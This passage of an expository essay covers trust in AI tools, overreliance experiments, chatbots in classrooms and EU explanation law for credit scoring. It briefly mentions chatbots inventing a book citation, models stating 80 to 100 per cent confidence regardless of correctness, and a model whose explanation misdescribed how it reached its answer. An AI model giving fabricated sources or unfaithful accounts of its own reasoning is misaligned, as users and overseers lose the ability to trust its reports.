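The last proposal is close to Wheeler's original advice, so the disagreement is narrower than it appears. Making failures conspicuous is good advice, but it works only for failures the tool can detect. A calculator may flicker when its battery is low, but the faulty Pentium chip gave no such warning.

Naeem and Hauser recognise that some errors would escape all these defences. Researchers have altered road signs in tiny ways that could make an AI system read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. Either sign would be normal at a junction, so the mistake is unlikely to conflict with anything the driver already believes. Naeem and Hauser reply that a few such errors don't make a generally reliable process unreliable, and that laws against tampering with signs can keep them rare. This may be enough to show that the driver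 formed her belief responsibly, but it doesn't make the junction safer for her, and laws against tampering can't prevent accidental errors.

### Does a tool have to disappear to become part of the mind?

Wheeler accepted for the sake of argument that a tool can be part of its user's mind only while she doesn't notice it. Naeem defends this condition in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*. If it holds, a noticeable tool is never part of her mind, and its strange classifications never count as her own beliefs.

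Naeem returns to the blind users of a camera that produces vibrations on the skin. A beginner attends to the vibrations and works out that there is a chair ahead. For her, the device is one of the things she perceives. An experienced user just perceives the chair, and the device has become part of what she perceives *with*. If thinking happens on the user's side of the boundary between user and world, a tool can be part of it only when used as the experienced user uses the camera.

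Critics object that people can also notice their own brains. A neuroscientist might watch scans of her brain on a monitor while she works, and her brain would still be part of her mind. Naeem answers that she would use her brain in exactly the same way if the monitor showed somebody else's. Noticing a thing matters only if she has to attend to it in order to use it. Similarly, an experienced user of the camera can stand in front of a mirror and use the device to perceive the device itself.

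Naeem's reply about Tetris is less convincing. Naeem suggests that turning a shape to learn something and dropping it into place are separate processes, and that players may not need to notice the shape during the first, but accepts that this needs further evidence. It is hard to see how a player could turn a shape to find out whether it fits without looking at it.

Smart and colleagues attack the condition more generally. Astrophysicists also have to decide whether something is part of a mechanism or merely affects it from outside, and nobody does so by asking what anyone experiences. Smart and colleagues see no reason to treat the mechanisms of thought differently, but they do explain why fluent use seemed so important in Otto's case. A critic can say that Otto believes only that the museum's address is *in his notebook*, and that he learns the address itself when he looks. Clark answered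 that Otto consults the notebook as automatically as Inga consults her memory.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that this answer causes trouble when philosophers apply the theory to chatbots. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but people should check what a language model tells them. So a person who uses one well consults it rather than treating it as part of her memory. Margondai and colleagues prefer the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019 for AI tools that extend a person's abilities. A tool can be an extender even if its user doesn't automatically accept what it tells her. The term also draws attention to dangers that a notebook doesn't pose, because an extender adapts to its user and someone could manipulate her through it. For instance, a company can change overnight how its chatbot answers.

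Designers can decide how to make a tool safe without settling this debate. If EarSpeak misses a table, Saira will walk into it whether or not EarSpeak is part of her mind. Naeem's distinction between using a thing and attending to it is still useful, because it explains how someone can rely on a tool without thinking and also examine it. Naeem and Hauser even imagine Saira using EarSpeak to read the output of a program that analyses EarSpeak's faults.

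### Chatbots as fluent speakers

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue that a chatbot's ease of use makes it hard for users to calibrate their trust, which means trusting it more where it is more reliable. A chatbot's replies are clear and confident whether they are right or wrong, and users can't tell which by inspecting the chatbot.

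Chatbots also make it easy to treat them as persons. ChatGPT's answers appeared word by word, as if someone were typing, and both ChatGPT and Google's Bard called themselves "I". Heersmink and colleagues think users may therefore believe the replies as readily as Burge's student believes her teacher.

In a 2023 test, ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, almost three centuries after Leonardo da Vinci's death. Bard, in an essay on the extended mind, cited an invented book by "Sutton" and "Levy", the surnames of two real philosophers who have written about the subject. A specialist would probably notice that the book doesn't exist, but a student might add it to her reading list.

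By July 2023, ChatGPT was giving 1502 as the date of the painting, which fixed one mistake but didn't help users recognise others. Heersmink and colleagues recommend checking results, and they also want developers to make chatbots seem less like people, link claims to sources and show a confidence level for each answer. They admit that constant reminders of a chatbot's limits would spoil the flow of conversation, which is part of what makes chatbots useful.

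Giving users a useful measure of a model's confidence is difficult. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models, when asked how sure they were, mostly gave figures between 80 and 100 per cent whether or not their answers were correct. A user who saw "90 per cent" beside every answer would soon ignore it.

### When seeing the workings doesn't help

To test whether a design produces calibrated trust, researchers have to look separately at what people do when the tool is right and when it is wrong. Suppose a tool is right with probability *p*. Let *a* be the proportion of questions that its user gets right when the tool is right, and *r* the proportion that she gets right when the tool is wrong. Her overall accuracy is

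*pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

If she always copied the tool, her accuracy would be *p*. To do better than that, she has to gain more by correcting its mistakes than she loses by rejecting its correct answers:

(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*).

If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time and its user wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its correct answers, she has to correct 45 per cent of its mistakes to be as accurate as the tool alone. So the more reliable a tool is, the harder it is for a user to improve on it.

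*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people correct more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works, in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a simple model. Some saw the formula that produced the model's predictions, and others saw only the predictions. The formula used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the model's presentation differed.

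People who saw the model's two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary apartments, where following them would have made them more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these prices than people who couldn't.

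The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that these apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model. Those who saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the strange number of bathrooms.

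This is some evidence against the idea that designers should keep a tool in view. The clue to the mistake was the apartment's bathrooms, and the formula drew attention away from them. The formula showed participants how the model reached its price, but they needed to ask whether the price made sense for this apartment. The participants were laypeople, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

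An explanation can also take too much effort to use. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, which is agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. Vasconcelos argues that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the benefit. Overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money participants could earn, and explanations did reduce it in some conditions. On this account, an explanation is most likely to help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check, and it may be reasonable to ignore a complicated explanation of an easy maze.

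### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain any answer in fluent prose that is easy to read but not necessarily easy to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) listened to people thinking aloud as they used a language model to answer objective questions. They then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people to test the features of the replies that had seemed to matter. When an answer came with an explanation, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

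The explanations led people to follow more of the correct answers but correct fewer of the mistakes. Contradictions in the explanations helped somewhat, because people could notice them and doubt the answer without knowing the subject. Most developers would want to remove these contradictions, but if they do so without fixing the wrong answers, users will lose that warning.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a much better result for explanations. Its participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of a model that was right 60 per cent of the time. They saw the model's prediction alone or with some further support:

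| Support | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | Over 68.3% | Over 36.2% | 72.5% |

Only people who saw the language model's explanations did better than they would have by copying every prediction. People who saw probabilities corrected more mistakes than those who saw the prediction alone, but they also rejected more correct answers and did slightly worse overall. This is some evidence against relying on displayed confidence to calibrate trust.

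The reported statistics imply that fewer than a hundred people took part in this comparison, so a larger study might well find a smaller advantage. Explanations may also have done better here than in Kim and colleagues' experiment because of the kind of task. An LSAT question usually includes the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the question's text. But a chatbot's explanation of why some fact about the world is true may consist of further claims that the reader would have to look up.

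People can also pay close attention to a chatbot without checking its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers, had 77 people complete three tasks with it, and measured how much of the misinformation affected their final answers. Those who relied too heavily on the chatbot often went back to its replies while they worked. The study doesn't show that going back to the replies caused the mistakes, but it suggests that Wheeler's worry covers only some cases, because these people were looking at the tool and still accepted its answers.

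Stated reasoning could make this problem better or worse. A reader might find an error in one of the steps, or might trust the answer more because it appears to have been thought through. To separate these effects, researchers have to vary the quality of the reasoning and the confidence of its tone independently. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this with moral judgements about pictures, using chains of reasoning that leave something out, contradict themselves or invent details. It also cites evidence that attitudes to AI are a better predictor than demographic characteristics of whether people spot its errors, and that people with favourable attitudes tend to rely on it too much. If so, the same reasoning could make a sceptic look for mistakes and reassure an enthusiast. A reader who finds no error has still checked only the stated steps, which may not reflect how the answer was reached.

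### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. The combination outperformed people alone when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Results varied widely between experiments, and Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments used simple classifiers.

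Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). On a test where individual scores typically vary by 10 points, people with AI would score about 5 points higher than people alone, but about 3.5 points lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

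AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, so this analysis itself needs checking. Its authors examined 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system examined more. Even if all 30 had been free of mistakes, as many as one in ten of all the papers could still have contained one. But the general pattern matches the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different experiments.

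In the new analysis, gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The result also doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone catch a mistake. Suppose a person who is right 60 per cent of the time uses a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, and its persuasive explanations lead her to copy every answer. Her score rises by 30 percentage points even though she catches none of the tool's mistakes.

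## What users learn from a tool and keep without it

Someone who copies every answer from an accurate tool loses that accuracy when she loses the tool. How well she does without it depends on what she learned while using it. David Krakauer, a mathematical biologist and president of the Santa Fe Institute, classifies tools on this basis. In a 2016 essay for Nautilus, he calls a tool *complementary* if people who have practised with it can later use a mental version instead. His examples include the abacus and the slide rule. He calls mechanical calculators, satellite navigation and machine learning systems *competitive*. They also improve performance, but when we lose them we are "no better than when we started".

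Nathanael Fast's 2019 post *Cognitive Artifacts* makes the stronger claim that competitive tools leave people worse off without them. Researchers testing either claim have to decide what to compare. Suppose a girl scores 40 per cent in an arithmetic test, uses a calculator for a term, and then scores 45 per cent without it. She has improved slightly, but if similar classmates who worked on paper now score 60 per cent, she probably learned less than she would have without the calculator. Most school experiments compare pupils with classmates in this way, so they can find harm even if nobody's skills have declined.

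The philosopher John Danaher, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubts that all tools fit into two categories. He thinks much better with a pen and notepad than without them, and he can't reproduce them in his head, but they don't do his thinking for him. He also suggests that the abacus and the calculator differ because users can see the procedure on an abacus and learn to carry it out mentally, while a calculator hides it behind the buttons. If that were the whole explanation, complementary tools would be the inspectable ones, and designers could make any tool complementary by showing people how it works.

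### Mental abacuses and satellite navigation

Each rod of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 36 and 59, a user sets 3 on the tens rod and 6 on the units rod, then adds 5 to the tens to make 8. The units rod has no room for 9 more, so she takes 1 away from it and adds 1 to the tens. The rods now show 95.

With practice, many users can calculate on an imagined abacus. In a three-year trial in India, published in 2016, David Barner and his colleagues tested whether ordinary schoolchildren can learn this technique. They randomly assigned 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, to either abacus lessons or extra lessons in standard mathematics. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, though their working memory did not improve, and the technique suited children who had started with good spatial memory. Krakauer is therefore right that an abacus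 can teach at least some children a skill they keep without it.

A child can learn "take away 1 and add 1 to the next rod" as a finger movement without realising that it works because 9 is 10 − 1. She would keep the skill without the abacus but still be unable to explain it, so for her the abacus is complementary but not fully inspectable.

Satellite navigation, by contrast, shows a driver the whole route, and she could check every turn against a map, but she may remember little of it afterwards. In a 2008 study by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues, people who followed a GPS device on foot drew less accurate sketch maps than people who had first walked the route with a guide. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that, among 50 regular drivers, those who had used GPS most had the worst spatial memory when navigating without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later,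 and the heavier users had declined more. Thirteen drivers is a very small group, and they may have differed in other ways besides GPS use. Tankelevitch, Glassman and colleagues (2025), in *Tools for Thought*, say only that relying on GPS "may negatively impact" people's sense of direction.

Publishing a navigation device's algorithm would probably not make drivers any better at finding their way, because the program compares thousands of junctions, which a person can't do in her head. A calculator that displayed its circuits' binary sums would show a method that suits circuits but very few people. People who use an abacus learn arithmetic because they have to carry out the steps themselves. A visible procedure helps users do that only if it is one that people can perform.

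### Tools that learners can take apart

Some designers have tried to build tools that people learn from by working out what the tool is doing. The mathematician Seymour Papert helped to create Logo, the children's programming language. Its best-known feature is a "turtle", a small robot or a shape on the screen that draws a line as it moves. In his book *Mindstorms* (1980), Papert described a child's attempt to draw a house as a square with a triangle on top. A program with the same mistake might look like this:

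```
TO HOUSE
  REPEAT 4 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 90]
  REPEAT 3 [FORWARD 100 RIGHT 120]
END
```

The turtle starts at the bottom left corner, facing up the screen. The first REPEAT line makes it draw the four walls and end where it began, facing up again. The second makes it go back up the left wall, turn 120 degrees, slant down into the middle of the house and return to its starting corner, so the roof lies on its side inside the house.

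Papert advised children to find such mistakes by walking the turtle's path themselves. A child who does this will notice that she starts the roof while standing on the floor. If she adds FORWARD 100 between the two lines, the triangle moves to the top of the wall, but it is still on its side because the turtle is facing straight up. When she adds RIGHT 30 after it, the turtle climbs to the ridge, comes down to the opposite wall and draws the bottom of the roof on its way back.

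She can do all this without knowing how the computer stores a number, and she will probably remember something about angles. Papert hoped for more, including better habits of thinking in general. The early evidence was disappointing. In 1984 Roy Pea and Midian Kurland reported that children who had spent a school year programming in Logo, where they could see and correct every instruction, were no better at planning a set of classroom chores than children who had not. The children who used Logo may still have learned to program.

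Mitchel Resnick, Robbie Berg and Michael Eisenberg applied a similar idea to scientific instruments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2000). They worried that students accept readings from electronic instruments without knowing how they work, so they had children build their own from sensors and tiny programmable computers. One girl made a bird feeder that took a photograph when a bird landed. A child who has chosen where to put the sensor may well realise that it might miss a very light bird. She still doesn't see how the computer chip works, but probably loses nothing by it. These stories about individual children are encouraging, but they can't show how much more the children learned than they would have from a bought instrument.

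By 1990, computers could already solve integrals that students spent months learning to do by hand. That year the mathematician Bruno Buchberger argued that students should not use such a program while they are learning integration, but should use it freely once they understand the method and have moved on to something else. For example, a student first works out by hand that the integral of 2*x* cos(*x*²) is sin(*x*²) plus a constant, by noticing that 2*x* is the derivative of *x*². When she meets the same integral a year later as one step in a physics problem, she can let the program solve it. Some teachers have preferred the opposite order, in which students try many examples on the computer, guess the rule and then prove it.

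The rule seems sensible but needs testing. One recent result fits it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The senior lawyers already knew how to draft a patent, so perhaps they could recognize what was good about the assistant's drafts.

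### Calculators in the classroom

Few schools waited for Buchberger's rule before letting pupils use calculators. In the 1970s some teachers feared that children would be unable to count "if their calculator batteries ever go dead". *The calculator analogy*, by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reviews the research that followed, including two meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis covered 79 studies, and Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54.

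Using calculators in lessons mostly didn't do the harm people had feared. Pupils who used calculators in both lessons and tests did better than pupils who didn't use them. Those who used them in lessons but took tests without them gained little or nothing, though they didn't fall behind. Pupils gained more when teachers had designed the lessons around calculators, for instance to explore a new idea, than when pupils used them only for drill or to check answers.

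Hembree and Dessart found one exception. Among average pupils in the fourth grade, who are about nine years old, long-term calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills on paper. Most of the pupils in these studies were still being taught arithmetic in the usual way, so the results provide little evidence about children who use a calculator instead of learning to add.

### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

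Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems and then took an exam on very similar problems without help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with a plain chatbot, a tutoring version, or only their notes and textbook.

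In one problem, pupils had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2*x* − 3*y* + 5 = 0. A pupil who asked the plain chatbot would usually get a complete solution. The tutoring version had instructions not to provide one. It prompted her to show her work so far or, if she had none, to say what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

The earlier working paper, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot. Adding these together gives the following scores out of 100:

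| | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutoring version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot improved practice scores by 48 per cent and reduced exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutoring version more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

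Neither group of pupils could follow GPT-4's workings, so hidden workings can't explain why only the plain chatbot did harm. An obvious explanation is that pupils learned less when they could get the answer just by asking. Another possible explanation is that the plain chatbot's mistakes confused them. It had to solve the problems itself and was right only 51 per cent of the time, whereas the tutoring version's instructions included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

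Bastani and colleagues found that when the plain chatbot tended to make errors of reasoning on a practice problem, pupils did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Most of the messages they sent it were requests for the answer. Both findings suggest that pupils were copying solutions without taking much in. To settle the matter, researchers would have to add a group whose chatbot always gave complete, correct solutions. If those pupils also did badly in the exam, the chatbot's mistakes could not be the reason.

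### Newer trials

Evidence from outside the classroom fits the Turkish result. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a 2026 analysis of ALEKS, an online mathematics program with millions of student users. Sina Rismanchian and his colleagues compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to give to one. After ChatGPT appeared, high school students gradually spent less time on word problems, 31 per cent less by the end of 2025. In supervised placement tests, students went from answering about 80 per cent of word problems correctly to about 60 per cent, but they did no worse on graphing problems. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but a general decline in mathematics would not explain why the graphing results didn't fall too.

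Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. The students had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In half the sessions, they could use ordinary ChatGPT. In an unaided test straight afterwards, students from these sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

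The students who used ChatGPT in this experiment mostly asked it to explain things. Those who had it write for them got better marks for the first essay, but this advantage was gone when they wrote another without help a week later. That fits the idea that getting a finished answer is what harms learning, but the evidence is weak because students chose how to use ChatGPT and only 9 per cent of its users, perhaps seven people, relied on it mainly to write. The tasks also differed between the two experiments. The Turkish pupils who copied solutions missed the practice that the exam required, while a Middlebury student could let ChatGPT draft a paragraph and still learn the facts by reading it.

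The largest trial so far is reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). Teachers of 55 university classes, with 7,200 students in total, designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student up about 12 places from the middle of a class of 100. Most of the teachers required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

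Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to teachers' knowledge of their own students. They may be right, but no class in the trial used a tool designed by someone else, so the comparison can't establish this. The teachers also made 33 kinds of tool, including role-plays and practice exams, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked.

### Hidden workings or ready-made answers?

Students in all these trials learned, sometimes a good deal, from models whose workings they could not see. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports that people who worked on mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for people with no help. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a trial in which two groups of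 students used the same AI tutor. For one group, a hidden algorithm also chose how difficult the next problem should be, and that group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam.

Children have always learned from teachers whose brains they can't inspect. A pupil needs an explanation of the subject that she can follow, even if it doesn't describe how the teacher or the program arrived at the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 could have taught a seven-year-old to add, although it misdescribed how the model got the answer.

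Hidden workings may also do harm less directly. Beginners have trouble noticing a tutoring program's mistakes, and their teacher can't predict which topics it will get wrong. None of these trials could measure how much this matters, because none compared an inspectable tutor with an opaque one. A proper test would need four groups, to vary independently whether pupils can see how the tool works and whether it gives them the answer.

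### Where the comparison with calculators fails

People who think schools will adapt to chatbots often point out that they adapted to calculators. Voinea and colleagues accept part of the comparison, since the effect of both tools depends heavily on how teachers use them. But they identify these differences:

- **Fluency.** A calculator displays a bare number, which a pupil still has to interpret. A chatbot's answer looks finished.
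- **Scope.** If friends want to split a bill, a calculator can divide the total, but somebody has to decide which numbers to add and what to divide by. A chatbot can do all of this and write the message asking for the money.
- **Checking.** If a pupil enters the right sum, she can rely on the calculator's answer. A chatbot may give a wrong answer to a perfectly clear question.

The difference in scope probably matters most for learning, but scope depends on the exercise as well as the tool. A calculator does only the arithmetic in a teenager's physics problem, but it does the whole exercise for a child who is learning to add, much as a chatbot does when it writes an older pupil's essay. This might be why Hembree and Dessart found harm among nine-year-olds and not among older pupils, although they did not test that explanation.

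Voinea and colleagues want designers to add "study modes" that offer hints instead of full answers, and to show sources, confidence levels and the model's reasoning. These proposals can conflict. A chatbot that displays its reasoning about the parallel line makes its answer easier to check but gives the pupil a complete solution to copy. A teacher might want the program to hide its reasoning until the pupil has tried the problem, then show it so the pupil can find her mistake.

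Schools also have to decide which skills are worth keeping. Danaher recalls Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing will make people forgetful. Few people now regret the invention of writing, and even if it weakened memory, readers gained far more than they lost. Danaher thinks this is a fair reply to a general fear of competitive tools, but he warns against assuming that every new tool will turn out as well.

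Bastani and colleagues say people should keep some skills because they need them to check the tool. They mention that the Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Similarly, if the pupil working on the parallel line has never learned about slopes, she is no more able to check a complete and correct solution from the chatbot than an answer alone.

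## What evaluation and law should require to be open

A pupil who understands slopes can check a chatbot's solution because the whole problem is in front of her. People whom a company turns down on a computer's advice usually have much less to go on. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Many people would say that the assessment should have been more transparent, but they could be asking for any of these:

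- disclosure of general facts about the system, such as what data it uses
- reasons for this particular decision
- access for expert inspectors, who can examine the system from the inside
- evidence of reliability, such as tests of how often it is right

Suppose the assessment adds up points for age, address and past payments. The operator refuses anyone with fewer than 60 points, and the woman has 52.

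| What she asks for | What she might get | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A leaflet listing age, address and past payments | How they affected her own score |
| Reasons | "Your address cost you 15 points. Without that you would have had 67." | Whether this is true, and whether an address should count |
| Expert access | A regulator's finding that the company applied the same rules to her as to everyone else | The rules, if the regulator has to keep them secret |
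| Evidence of reliability | An estimate that 20 per cent of people with her score would fail to pay | Whether she would be one of them |

An applicant needs to see the reasons for her score to have something to dispute. She might reply that she moved house two years ago and the company has the wrong address. But she can't find out on her own whether the company treats whole neighbourhoods unfairly. An inspector could, by running the program on thousands of pairs of applicants who differ only in where they live. Somebody also has to test whether the score predicts anything, because if it doesn't, even a perfect explanation of it won't help anyone.

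The test is hard to run because an operator that refuses everyone below 60 has no customers with 52 points, so it never learns how many of them would have paid. It could find out by accepting 200 such applicants, chosen at random, for a year. Even if none of them paid, it would lose only 200 × 12 × €10 = €24,000 in fees.

### The case of the €10 phone contract

The real woman, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. The authority ordered the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give CK this information. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a protected trade secret.

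The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that she couldn't work out from this how it had arrived at her score. The agency told her nothing more after the ruling. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK challenged that decision in a Vienna court.

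The court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list was:

1. the personal data that the agency had used
2. the mathematical formula
3. the value that the agency had given her for each factor
4. the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received described her credit standing as very good, yet the assessment sent to the operator rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The agency seems to have explained a different score from the one the operator received.

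The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand the decision from either.

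The judges drew much the same distinction as the one between the steps of the bank's loan model and the reasons for its decision. But they objected to handing over a *complex* formula and nothing else. If the agency did add up a few numbers with equal weights, the formula and CK's own values would be the clearest explanation she could get, and a company should not treat the ruling as permission to withhold them.

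The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a different kind of explanation, one that tells CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is easy to understand, but it lets the company choose which changes to mention. The woman with 52 points needed eight more. She might have had them if she had been ten years older, lived in another street or paid one bill on time. All three statements could be true, and a company that wanted to avoid a dispute about using her address could mention only the bill. With a more complicated model, the effect of one change may also depend on the rest of the data, as it did with Mrs Hall's sleeping tablets.

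The Vienna judges worried that a company could make up an explanation if people like CK had no way to check it. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her the expert's list of other people's scores. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

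CK therefore gets reasons, and a court or regulator gets the access it needs to check whether they are faithful. This division is sensible because she needs to understand the decision, and the court or regulator is better placed to test the explanation. It is also slow, as more than five years passed between the first Austrian judgment and the European one, which still left the Vienna court to decide the case.

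The agency could not have argued that it only calculated a score and the operator made the decision, because the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 had already ruled out that defence. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that since that judgment, a credit score has counted as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. However, this part of the GDPR may not apply if a clerk treats the score as one consideration among many.

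### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of those cases. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including judging whether people are creditworthy. It puts different duties on providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it in their work.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate it was in tests and what circumstances could make it less accurate. Most of these requirements concern disclosure and evidence of reliability. A provider could comply even if nobody can trace how the model gets from input to output, as long as deployers know what the output means and when to doubt it.

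Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The overreliance experiments described earlier give reason not to expect much from this alone, because people often followed a wrong prediction even when they were free to reject it.

Article 86, the European Union's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a clerk was involved, as long as the decision relied on the system's output. It applies only where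 no other EU law already gives her the same right, so CK would still start with the GDPR.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, changed the timetable but left the wording of these three articles alone:

| Article | Who benefits | Starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Deployers | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
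| 14, human oversight | The people in charge of the system | The same dates |
| 86, explanation | The person affected | 2 August 2026, the original date |

In the recitals to the Omnibus, legislators mention that technical standards were late and that member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time. They postponed the chapter containing Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date still stands.

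On a literal reading, though, that date may have little effect. The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless their design is significantly changed afterwards. That includes every credit-scoring system in use today. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is also postponed, so a bank could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and none after that if it keeps its old model. Public authorities' systems must still comply by 2 August 2030. Courts may read the text more generously, but for now a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

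### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Neither law requires a bank to use a particular kind of model, but Rudin thinks the kind of model should matter. In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argued that a program written to explain an opaque model can't be right about it in every case, because it would then do the same job and nobody would need the original. If the explanation program agrees with the bank's model about nine applicants in ten, the tenth gets reasons from a program that would have made a different decision.

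She also denied that people have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin and her colleagues used data from Florida to find a short list of rules that would do the same job:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
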